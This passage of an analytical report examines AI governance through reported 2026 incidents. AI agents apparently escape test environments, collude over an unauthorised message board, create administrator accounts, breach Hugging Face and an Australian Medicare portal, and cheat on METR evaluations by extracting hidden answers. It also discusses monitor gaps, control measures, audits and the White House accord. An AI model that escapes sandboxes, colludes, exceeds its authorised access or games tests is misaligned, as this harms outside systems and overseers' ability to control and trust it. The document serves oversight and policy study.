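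Failing to cover a model is a more serious mistake than requiring an unnecessary audit, because the model could cause harm that no later rule can undo, whereas the retailer can easily afford the audit. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that this might require another law. But none of the three states lets a regulator designate a risky developer below the thresholds, as the European Commission can with models and the OCC can with banks.

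A better rule would probably use each criterion for a different purpose. Developers that train a model above a fairly low compute threshold would have to notify the state and test the model, and the results would determine the safeguards. The governance duties would apply to the whole company, and revenue would affect only how much paperwork it owes. A developer that trained a dangerous model below that compute threshold could still escape notice unless an employee or a customer told the state.

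## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments

In 2026, AI agents from several developers left their test environments and reached outside systems without permission. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The state laws reserve most duties for companies with large revenues, and the failures that drew most attention that year happened at large companies. But these failures happened during training and testing, whereas most safety frameworks centre on the decision to release a model.

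### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had reduced their usual safeguards so the tests would measure their full ability. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents in these tests apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

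The attack began on 11 July and ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the likely source only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had stopped the attack. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

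OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack:

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or grasp its importance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to a cyber evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
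| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had administrator control of a shared system | They took the system offline and rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual activity again | Responders began stopping the evaluations within six hours |

### Which line should have noticed

OpenAI does not describe its teams in terms of the three lines model, but the model helps to show where the failure occurred. The researchers who run evaluations are in the first line and are best placed to notice an agent behaving oddly, as somebody did in late May. The people who monitor security do second-line work, and they received alerts on 27 June and 5 July. Both groups therefore had warnings before the attack, but nobody connected the warnings.

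On 5 July the responders treated the problem as an ordinary security breach. They removed exposed passwords and blocked the route the intruder had used. These steps were sensible, but the responders did not ask why the agents were cooperating or whether they would try again. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not always fit its categories of safety or security incident, and that responding to it may take several specialist teams. This is a well-documented example of the kind of gap Schuett expected the three lines model to close.

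OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company also did not run its automated monitors on these evaluations. The monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating or sabotage, and they already covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the event, when it knew what to look for.

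An internal auditor without a deep understanding of the models could have found this gap by comparing a list of every place where agents were running with a list of the places the monitors covered, then asking about the differences. But the OpenAI safety framework that Stelling and colleagues graded gave internal auditors no role.

The agents had also undermined the separation of duties by creating administrator accounts. OpenAI's staff removed 22 of these accounts during the response in July. OpenAI now aims to use several independent controls, so that an agent that defeats one still faces the others.

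A shortage of people doesn't explain much of this, because OpenAI had separate researchers, responders and on-call staff. A company of six could not have divided the work that way, but the person there who saw the message board in May would probably have sat next to the person who handled the alert in June. Larger developers need formal ways to pass on warnings partly because they divide the work.

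### Who could stop the work

The responders stopped an evaluation on 19 July, so they evidently had the practical means to do so on 27 June. It is less clear who had the authority to decide. OpenAI's improvement plan includes clarifying who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart, which suggests that some staff did not know this in June.

The new rule for severe alerts addresses the other half of the problem, how sure people must be before they stop. An alert now goes to staff at any hour, and if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This shifts the burden of proof to those who want to continue. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Frequent false alarms could still weaken the rule, since tired staff may become quick to dismiss alerts.

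A small developer could adopt the rule but could not keep someone on call day and night. It would need a system that stops the agents automatically when nobody answers an alert, which OpenAI is also building. This compensating control may work better than on-call staff, because agents act faster than people can read an alert.

The decision to restart deserved as much scrutiny as the decision not to stop. Evaluations resumed two days after responders found an intruder with administrator control, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July. Researchers who want the evaluation results should not approve a restart. A second-line manager could approve it after checking that the company understands what went wrong, not only that the system works again.

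OpenAI's standing committees deal mainly with releases and safeguards, so they were poorly placed to help. The company says its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee have reviewed the investigation and the repairs, but this happened after the event. Even the safety review that OpenAI now requires before internal use might come too late, because tests like these can take place while the model is still in research.

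### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike, which worked in support of OpenAI's lawyers, to check its main technical findings. OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The first visit was to last two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data each time.

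They received the messages the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke at some length with nine researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

The agreed scope was narrower. It covered only 26 June to 13 July, a period set by OpenAI that left out the sightings in May and the events that led to the alert of 19 July. The reviewers had seven questions to answer, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions, but none about the people involved. The scope also excluded the quality of the safeguards, of OpenAI's own investigation and of its planned repairs, so the reviewers could not judge why on-call staff let the evaluation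 continue.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general account of the terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with developers, and that fear of discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future affected its choices during drafting, though it stands by its findings.

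The volume of material also weakened the review. Three people could hardly have read it all in six days, so the reviewers relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. A bank's auditors would not ask a department under investigation to summarise its own records. The reviewers caught errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

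The review was still worth having because METR and OpenAI differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that were looking for the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main motive.

METR had earlier called for much broader investigations. These would trace the behaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong went further, calling for reviewers to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that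 investigates air crashes, by law if necessary. With a legal right of access, reviewers would also not have to worry that a critical report might keep them from being invited back.

### The California lawsuit

A court may now examine the questions about people that METR could not. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which do not depend on SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and it blames the company's internal culture.

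According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI's own account supports only some of the state's allegations. It confirms the missed signs but gives no indication that staff were afraid to report them.

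According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which relays an NBC News report, adds that the company had disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The incidents may vary greatly in seriousness, but if the figures are right, outsiders who relied on OpenAI's disclosures knew of about a third of them.

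### Anthropic, Meta, Google and a shared contractor

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The Anadolu news agency reported that the evaluations dated back to April. This was a simpler failure than OpenAI's because people had set up the tests incorrectly. Before each test, a second person could have checked that the agents had no route to real systems. Such a check takes little effort and resembles the two-person approval that Anthropic already required for access to model weights.

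Anthropic could have stopped these tests but did not do so in time because it believed they were sealed. In a 31 August post, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Meta and Google had incidents during tests run with the same contractor, Irregular, which evaluates the security risks of AI models. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI also referred to incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute, and described them as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

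Few developers can build realistic cyber tests alone, so using a specialist is reasonable. But when several developers use the same contractor, a single error in its methods can affect all of them. The contractor may also be the first to notice a pattern, while each client sees only its own incident and attributes it to bad luck. Sharing a contractor therefore concentrates risk in a way that no single developer's safety framework would reveal.

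Outsourcing can also make it unclear who has the authority to stop a test. The contractor's staff may see the agent misbehave but hesitate to end a test that a client has paid for, while the client assumes that the contractor is watching. A developer could reduce this risk by explicitly authorizing those staff to end a test and by monitoring the test too. It could also require the contractor to warn its other clients when something goes wrong.

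### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent collecting data on public health spending accessed three Australian government websites, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It obtained private files containing general Medicare data as well as public information, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI says the agent did not access any patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach minor.

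Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates of the delay, based on documents tabled on 23 November. The access took place on 19 June, and OpenAI had an internal record of it by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the access, it sent an email to a public inbox for tip-offs. The message then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the access, which points to the same weak monitoring as in the Hugging Face case. It then took at least another 29 days to tell the government and did so by emailing a tip-off inbox, which suggests that it had no clear procedure for notifying governments. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. Altman may not have known about the breach, but in that case his staff had not told him something the deputy prime minister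 would have wanted to know.

Nobody could stop the agent, because it had finished before anyone at OpenAI noticed. The government was even less able to act, since it did not know there was anything to investigate. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out that companies could decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents.

In October an Australian parliamentary committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. The government also plans a regulator that can evaluate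 models independently and impose penalties, and expects to give some protection to companies that report promptly. This protection is sensible because a company that expects punishment has a reason not to search thoroughly for incidents.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government published the review's recommendations but not its findings. Other developers therefore cannot use the review to learn where the delay arose inside OpenAI.

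### Pauses and a shelved model

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI shut down the prototype and locked away its weights. This took several days, and on 29 July staff found another version of the model still running and shut it down. To stop a model quickly, a company needs an accurate register of every copy.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the models it planned to release. Axios reported in August that this pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment work and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It now requires that the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored whenever the model has access to tools in training or evaluations.

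OpenAI says these measures came at significant cost and delayed its research, which makes them more convincing than a promise in a framework. But the company judged for itself when it was safe to resume. It restarted the large run two days after METR published a review that did not cover the new safeguards.

Another agent got around network restrictions during a training run on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and, by 25 September, had announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The new safeguards did not prevent the incident, but the company noticed and reacted in days instead of weeks.

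At the end of September, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is the best evidence in these cases that internal governance can work, because the tests led executives to give up the release before customers had the model, despite their commercial interest in going ahead.

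The executives' reasons are less clear. By then California was investigating OpenAI, Australia had learned of the Medicare breach, and another release that went wrong would have been very expensive. The executives might decide differently under less pressure, and OpenAI could reverse the decision without asking anyone outside the company.

According to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI announced on 16 November that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. The evaluators will be less useful if this testing covers only the models that OpenAI intends to sell, which would have excluded the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

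## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Seven weeks before OpenAI announced its four evaluators, it joined five other companies in a broader promise to let outsiders check their safety controls. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Trump signed an executive order the same day telling federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence".

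The accord fills about a page and is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it carries no penalties and that no federal agency is responsible for supervising compliance. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) notes that the accord is worded as what companies "should" do. However, the signatories say they are committed to these steps whether or not the law requires them.

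### Four layers of checks

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length. The accord describes four layers, which roughly match the three lines model plus an outside auditor and the board. In the first row of the table, "alignment" means whether a model does what its developer intends.

| Layer | What each company should do | Nearest role in the three lines model |
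|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | First line, with some second-line monitoring |
| Internal team | Ensure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Second line or internal audit, depending on how the company sets it up |
| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | None, though it complements internal audit |
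| Independent board committee | Oversee the work, receive reports and ensure that someone fixes any problems | The board, to which the lines report |

The internal team is the hardest to classify because testing whether a control works is an internal auditor's job, while getting it repaired is a manager's. If the same people repair a faulty monitor and then test it, they are checking their own work, which neither the IIA nor the EBA would accept from internal auditors. A company can avoid this by having the team report faults and engineers repair them, but it would still need a second line to challenge decisions before anything goes wrong. The accord doesn't mention a chief risk officer or anyone else with that job.

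The reporting lines are better, because the committee is to hear directly from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, so bad news can reach it without going through the chief executive. That might have helped at OpenAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that the company ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging Face.

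The accord's most serious omission is that it doesn't let the committee delay a release, halt a training run or refuse a restart. Suppose the outside auditor reports, three days before a company plans to release a new model, that the company's monitors miss a tenth of what its agents do. The company could release the model on schedule, repair the monitors the following month and still have kept its promise. A bank's risk committee usually can't block a loan either, but a bank also has a supervisor who can give it orders.

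An auditor who checks only whether controls operate as intended could approve a weak control, such as reviewing one conversation in a million, if the company does the reviews it planned. The same is true of the audit that Illinois law requires.

### The dates agreed in December

Trump put a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The force had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it also told developers to report incidents.

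On 3 December, members of the force met representatives of the signatories. A Reuters report carried by CNA (2026) gives the dates they agreed:

- by 31 December 2026, form the internal team and hire the external auditor
- by 31 December 2026, announce a plan for the technical controls that monitor models
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum standards for internal controls in place
- by 31 January 2027, have the independent board committee meet to review compliance

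The second of these deadlines is only for a plan. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House statement more fully, as promising "a roadmap and timeline". The controls that would keep a model from breaking into other people's computers therefore have no agreed date. The wording on the board committee is also weak, since the companies only "will aim to" have it meet.

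Each company is to hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, so the company and auditor may have to agree on the scope of the audit without knowing what the controls should achieve. The committee's first review is due on the same day as the standards. The auditor may have had only a few weeks to work by then, so the directors will probably see contracts and plans instead of test results. It would have been better to agree on the standards first and then let the committee choose the auditor.

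The timetable is much shorter than the eighteen months the OCC gives a growing bank, but a company rushing to hire an auditor is likely to choose a firm it already works with.

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that the meeting added heft to the accord. The meeting did make some of the promises easier to check, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. The FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers, so a signatory that falsely advertised a completed audit would take some legal risk, though one that quietly missed the date would take much less.

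Accounts of the December meeting do not identify any company's auditor, internal team or committee. OpenAI and Anthropic probably have the least to build, since OpenAI already has its Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic has its Trust and a procedure for outside review in some cases. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a significant positive step, but the Meta framework that Stelling and colleagues graded had no role for internal auditors. Google had removed the names of its safety councils from its framework, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a new committee changes anything. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expressed support after the signing, saying that safety and innovation do not conflict, but his statement did not include a plan. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which the White House listed as the participant in December.

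### Who counts as an independent auditor

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so rules that favour accredited assessors would bring it business. But The National Law Review identifies much the same gaps, and adds that companies do not have to publish the results.

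Desai gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its controls, agrees to assess only some of them and then issues a favourable report. Customers may take that report as an endorsement of the whole system. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria, have their work independently reviewed, and state what they left out. These are ordinary requirements in financial auditing, and none of them depends on hiring a firm like hers.

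Desai's case for accreditation is weaker. Accreditation can show that an assessor follows a sound procedure, but not that the assessor could tell when a model is hiding what it can do. She accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the other lacks. She points to a joint service from AICPA, the American accountants' body, and the company AIUC. The service combines a standard examination of a firm's data controls with technical tests of AI agents every quarter, which is roughly how often developers release major models.

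The accord lets a company use either an "auditor" or an "evaluator", but these are different jobs. An accounting firm might be able to establish that two people approved every copy of a model's weights but be unable to judge a biological weapons test. A specialist laboratory might have the opposite strengths. A company needs both, but it could satisfy the accord's wording with whichever it found more comfortable.

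Politics may further narrow the choice of evaluator. Eastland reports that administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to this work because many of their staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. The accord marks a change in attitude, but a company that wants good relations with the White House might still pass over the most expert evaluator for a less controversial one.

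### Evaluators who work inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have separately made a more unusual promise, to host embedded outside evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the Indian news agency ANI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the promised access as similar to an employee's.

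Such access could remove the main limits on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. That investigation was brief and began only after the event. An evaluator already working in the building in May might have seen the agents' message board, or heard about it from a colleague, in time to act.

The arrangement resembles the way US supervisors post examiners permanently at the largest banks. However, those examiners are public officials with legal powers, and a bank cannot remove them, whereas an embedded evaluator stays only with the developer's permission. Working beside the same people for a year may also make it harder for an evaluator to write a damaging report about them. Access alone is not enough either, since Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found many of its problems but did not act forcefully on them.

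The promise would be more useful if the evaluators reported to the independent board committee and could warn it without an executive's approval. The four evaluators OpenAI announced in November may be its way of keeping the promise, but monitoring pre-release tests gives them a narrower view of the company than an employee has.

### An independent committee under a controlling founder

Directors can be independent of a company's managers and still depend on the person who controls the shareholder votes. Many technology companies have two classes of shares, one with more votes per share than the other. A founder who owns 14% of the shares has about 62% of the votes if the founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one. Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of Meta's votes through shares of this kind, and he also chairs its board.

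Such a founder can elect every director and decline to re-elect one who causes trouble. A test based on recent employment, like the OCC's, would not detect this dependence, because a director might never have worked for the company or sold it anything and still owe the seat entirely to the founder.

The committee would still have some power. Directors owe legal duties to the company and all its shareholders, and they can demand documents and record their objections. A listed US company must also tell investors if a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates. A founder may well choose to delay a model by two weeks rather than explain such a resignation.

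The Sarbanes-Oxley Act offers a stronger model. It requires a listed company's audit committee to consist of independent directors, with few exceptions, even where a founder controls the votes. The committee, not the chief executive, hires, pays and oversees the accounting firm. A signatory could give its AI committee the same power over the safety auditor, along with a budget for its own experts and the right to hold back a release until the full board has voted in writing. The founder could still replace the board, but could no longer overrule the committee without leaving a record.

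Taking away the founder's votes would not solve the whole problem. No shareholder controlled OpenAI's board when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, he returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Anthropic designed its Trust to choose some of the company's directors. This gives those directors some independence from the chief executive, but they too would need the support of staff and investors to enforce an unpopular decision.

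### The same promise from very different companies

The accord does not distinguish between firms in any of the ways that financial rules do. It sets no threshold, has no general standard of proportionality and gives nobody the power to designate a developer as risky. Nvidia and Anthropic made the same four promises, although Nvidia is mainly a chip maker. The promises still have some meaning for Nvidia, which trains models and has published a safety framework. But its largest influence on AI risk probably comes from who gets its chips and how secure those chips are, and the accord covers neither.

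The board committee's role also varies by company. At Anthropic, almost everything the directors discuss concerns AI. SpaceX's directors also oversee rockets and satellites, and Google's parent, Alphabet, has a large advertising business. A committee at either company needs members who can spend enough time on AI models to understand the reports.

Even morally, the promises bind only the six developers that signed. All six are among the twelve whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded. The other six, Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42, did not sign, and G42 had the second-highest governance score. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI did not sign either. Their freely downloadable models come close to the American frontier, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

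Smaller developers had already complained about rules made without them, according to Nolan's report on an earlier voluntary framework. Under that framework, which dates from August 2026, the government can review a powerful model for up to 30 days before its release. The administration discussed the framework with a handful of companies and did not plan to publish it. It appears not to cover models with freely available weights. Smaller and open-source laboratories feared that customers would come to prefer closed models with apparent government approval, which would further entrench the largest companies.

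These complaints apply only partly to the accord, because its text is public and nobody needs approval to release a model. But the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the accord raises the possibility of turning its steps into law. A small developer could then face standards that its largest competitors wrote for themselves. The companies also need to take some care under competition law when they meet, especially if they move from discussing audits to agreeing when to release models.

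Desai warns that an assessment too expensive for small firms would leave gaps in the market, and she wants expectations to match the risk. The six-person developer could not staff four separate layers, so it would need substitutes such as an outside director and a hired expert.

### The case for starting with a pledge

Zuckerberg defended the accord by saying "this is a start". A short pledge has advantages. The companies could sign it at once, while Duball describes Congress as at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had made the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete. The National Law Review argues that a requirement to have working controls and an outside check may last longer than detailed technical rules. Trial audits would also show lawmakers what an audit costs and what it can find before they make audits compulsory.

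The blogger thezvi, in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, calls the accord modest but genuine progress. That seems fair given the administration's earlier hostility to outside evaluators. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thinks it balances regulation with room to innovate. His colleague Robin Jia doubts that self-policing deserves so much faith after the summer's hacking incidents, as AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm.

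The accord has a precedent in the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies in July 2023, which included promises to test their models internally and externally. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites a review by *MIT Technology Review* a year later that found progress on adversarial testing, cybersecurity and protection against insiders. It is unclear how much of this the companies would have done anyway. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only some explicitly said yes.

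The review found more work to do on public reporting of what models can do and on ways for outsiders to report problems. Companies had apparently made more progress on work they could do privately. The accord has the same weakness, since a signatory can complete all four layers without publishing the auditor's name, the scope of the audit or any findings.

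## How AI developers differ from banks in risk concentration and verifiability

An accounting firm auditing a bank works from books that follow accounting rules, and readers of the accounts can tell roughly how much money is at stake. An auditor of an AI developer that signed the accord has no agreed rules for turning test results into a measure of safety, and can tell little from the developer's size about how much harm its models could do.

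### What a balance sheet measures

A supervisor can estimate the rough scale of a bank's worst direct loss from its total assets alone, because those assets are mostly loans and bonds funded with other people's money. If every loan at a savings bank with €1.5 billion in assets went bad, its depositors and other creditors could lose about €1.5 billion. That figure doesn't capture some dangers, such as guarantees the bank has given and the panic that one failure can cause at other banks, or differences between banks of the same size, as Silicon Valley Bank showed.

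No figure in a developer's accounts sets a similar limit on the harm it can do. A bank harms its depositors mainly by failing, so rules that keep it solvent also protect them. A developer can do great harm while its profits are rising, or go bankrupt and hurt only its investors and staff. The authorities can close a failed bank and sell its loans, but closing a developer would not recover a copy of its weights that had already left its control.

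Headcount and revenue are poor substitutes for assets. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, had over 50 employees and had raised $7 billion by late August 2026, or up to $140 million per employee, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. In July, Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) put the company's value at about $32 billion, although it had no product and had given no public demonstration in two years. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects Nvidia's investment to let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months.

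These figures show that a company can have the means to train a frontier model even if it would count as tiny by headcount or sales. They do not show that SSI has a dangerous model. Globes reported that one investor expected SSI's first model within days, but outsiders had no test results to judge it by.

Training compute is a better guide, but it doesn't measure how well the company guards the weights or what tools it later gives the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines frontier systems by capability. A general-purpose system qualifies if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Unlike a fixed compute threshold, this definition adjusts as the field advances.

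### Where a developer's potential harm lies

The law requires banks to spread their risk across many borrowers. A European bank, for example, generally may not expose more than a quarter of its core capital to a single client. An AI developer cannot spread its risk in the same way because its best model may run in every product and internal tool, and a dangerous flaw in that model would carry over to all of them.

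A few people can be enough to cause a failure at an AI developer. In a company of 40, two or three engineers may control access to the weights, training systems and monitoring. Larger developers can have the same weakness, since one employee was apparently able to change Grok's instructions alone.

Much of the risk also arises before a model has any customers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It examined whether the AI agents these companies use internally might act against their developer's wishes. An agent that writes a company's code can reach systems that customers never see, and it earns no revenue that would bring the company over a legal threshold. The July attack on Hugging Face came from this kind of internal work.

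A thief who copies an AI model's weights has the whole model and can cause harm with it without the company's involvement, whereas a bank robber can take only what is in the vault. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers. They warn that a company may defend its public service well, with limits on use and checks for abuse, but leave its training systems more exposed.

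### A capital ratio and a claim that a model is safe

Anyone with the figures can calculate a bank's capital ratio, which is its capital divided by its assets, weighted for risk. Capital absorbs losses before depositors do. A savings bank with €90 million in capital and €750 million in risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 12%. If it loses €30 million on bad loans, its capital falls to €60 million and its ratio to about 8%, the basic international minimum.

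Accounting rules determine when the bank must record the loss. An outside auditor tests the books, for instance by asking borrowers to confirm what they owe, and examiners have a legal right to see the loan files. The ratio can still mislead. Some large banks calculate risk weights with their own models, and SVB's ratio looked healthy because the rules let it leave out most of the fall in the value of its bonds. But SVB disclosed that fall elsewhere in its accounts, so a careful reader could adjust the ratio for it.

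A developer's claim that a model is safe usually means that tests found no dangerous ability, or that its safeguards would contain one. Other industries with dangerous products state the acceptable risk as a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

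AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. A model that passes a certain test, such as finding software flaws unaided, triggers stronger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect outside conditions, such as how many criminals would use the ability and how well their targets can defend themselves. The same model could therefore become more dangerous without scoring any higher on the test.

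Some developers also judge a model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. This can hide a steady increase in risk. If each of ten models is 10% riskier than the one before, every comparison looks tolerable, but the last model is about 2.6 times as risky as the original baseline.

Campos and colleagues propose something closer to a capital ratio. A developer would first set a tolerance, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. It would then set a minimum strength of safeguards for each level of dangerous ability, much as a bank must hold more capital against riskier loans. If the safeguards fell short, development would stop until they improved. Setting these minimums is difficult because it depends on experts' estimates of how test scores translate into attacks, and AI developers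 have only a few years of incidents to learn from, while bankers have centuries of defaults.

### Tests that mislead or run out

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that produced three incompatible results. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. But the model often cheated, and its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with that set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

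| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. This is like a bank's capital ratio being either 1% or 24%, depending on how the examiner treated one type of loan. METR did not consider any of the estimates robust. It still concluded, based on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research.

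Besides the cheating, evaluators are running out of tests that are long enough. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or longer, so a handful of results can move an estimate a great deal. Longer tasks would help, but a task that takes an expert a month is expensive to write and check, and a new model may master it within a year.

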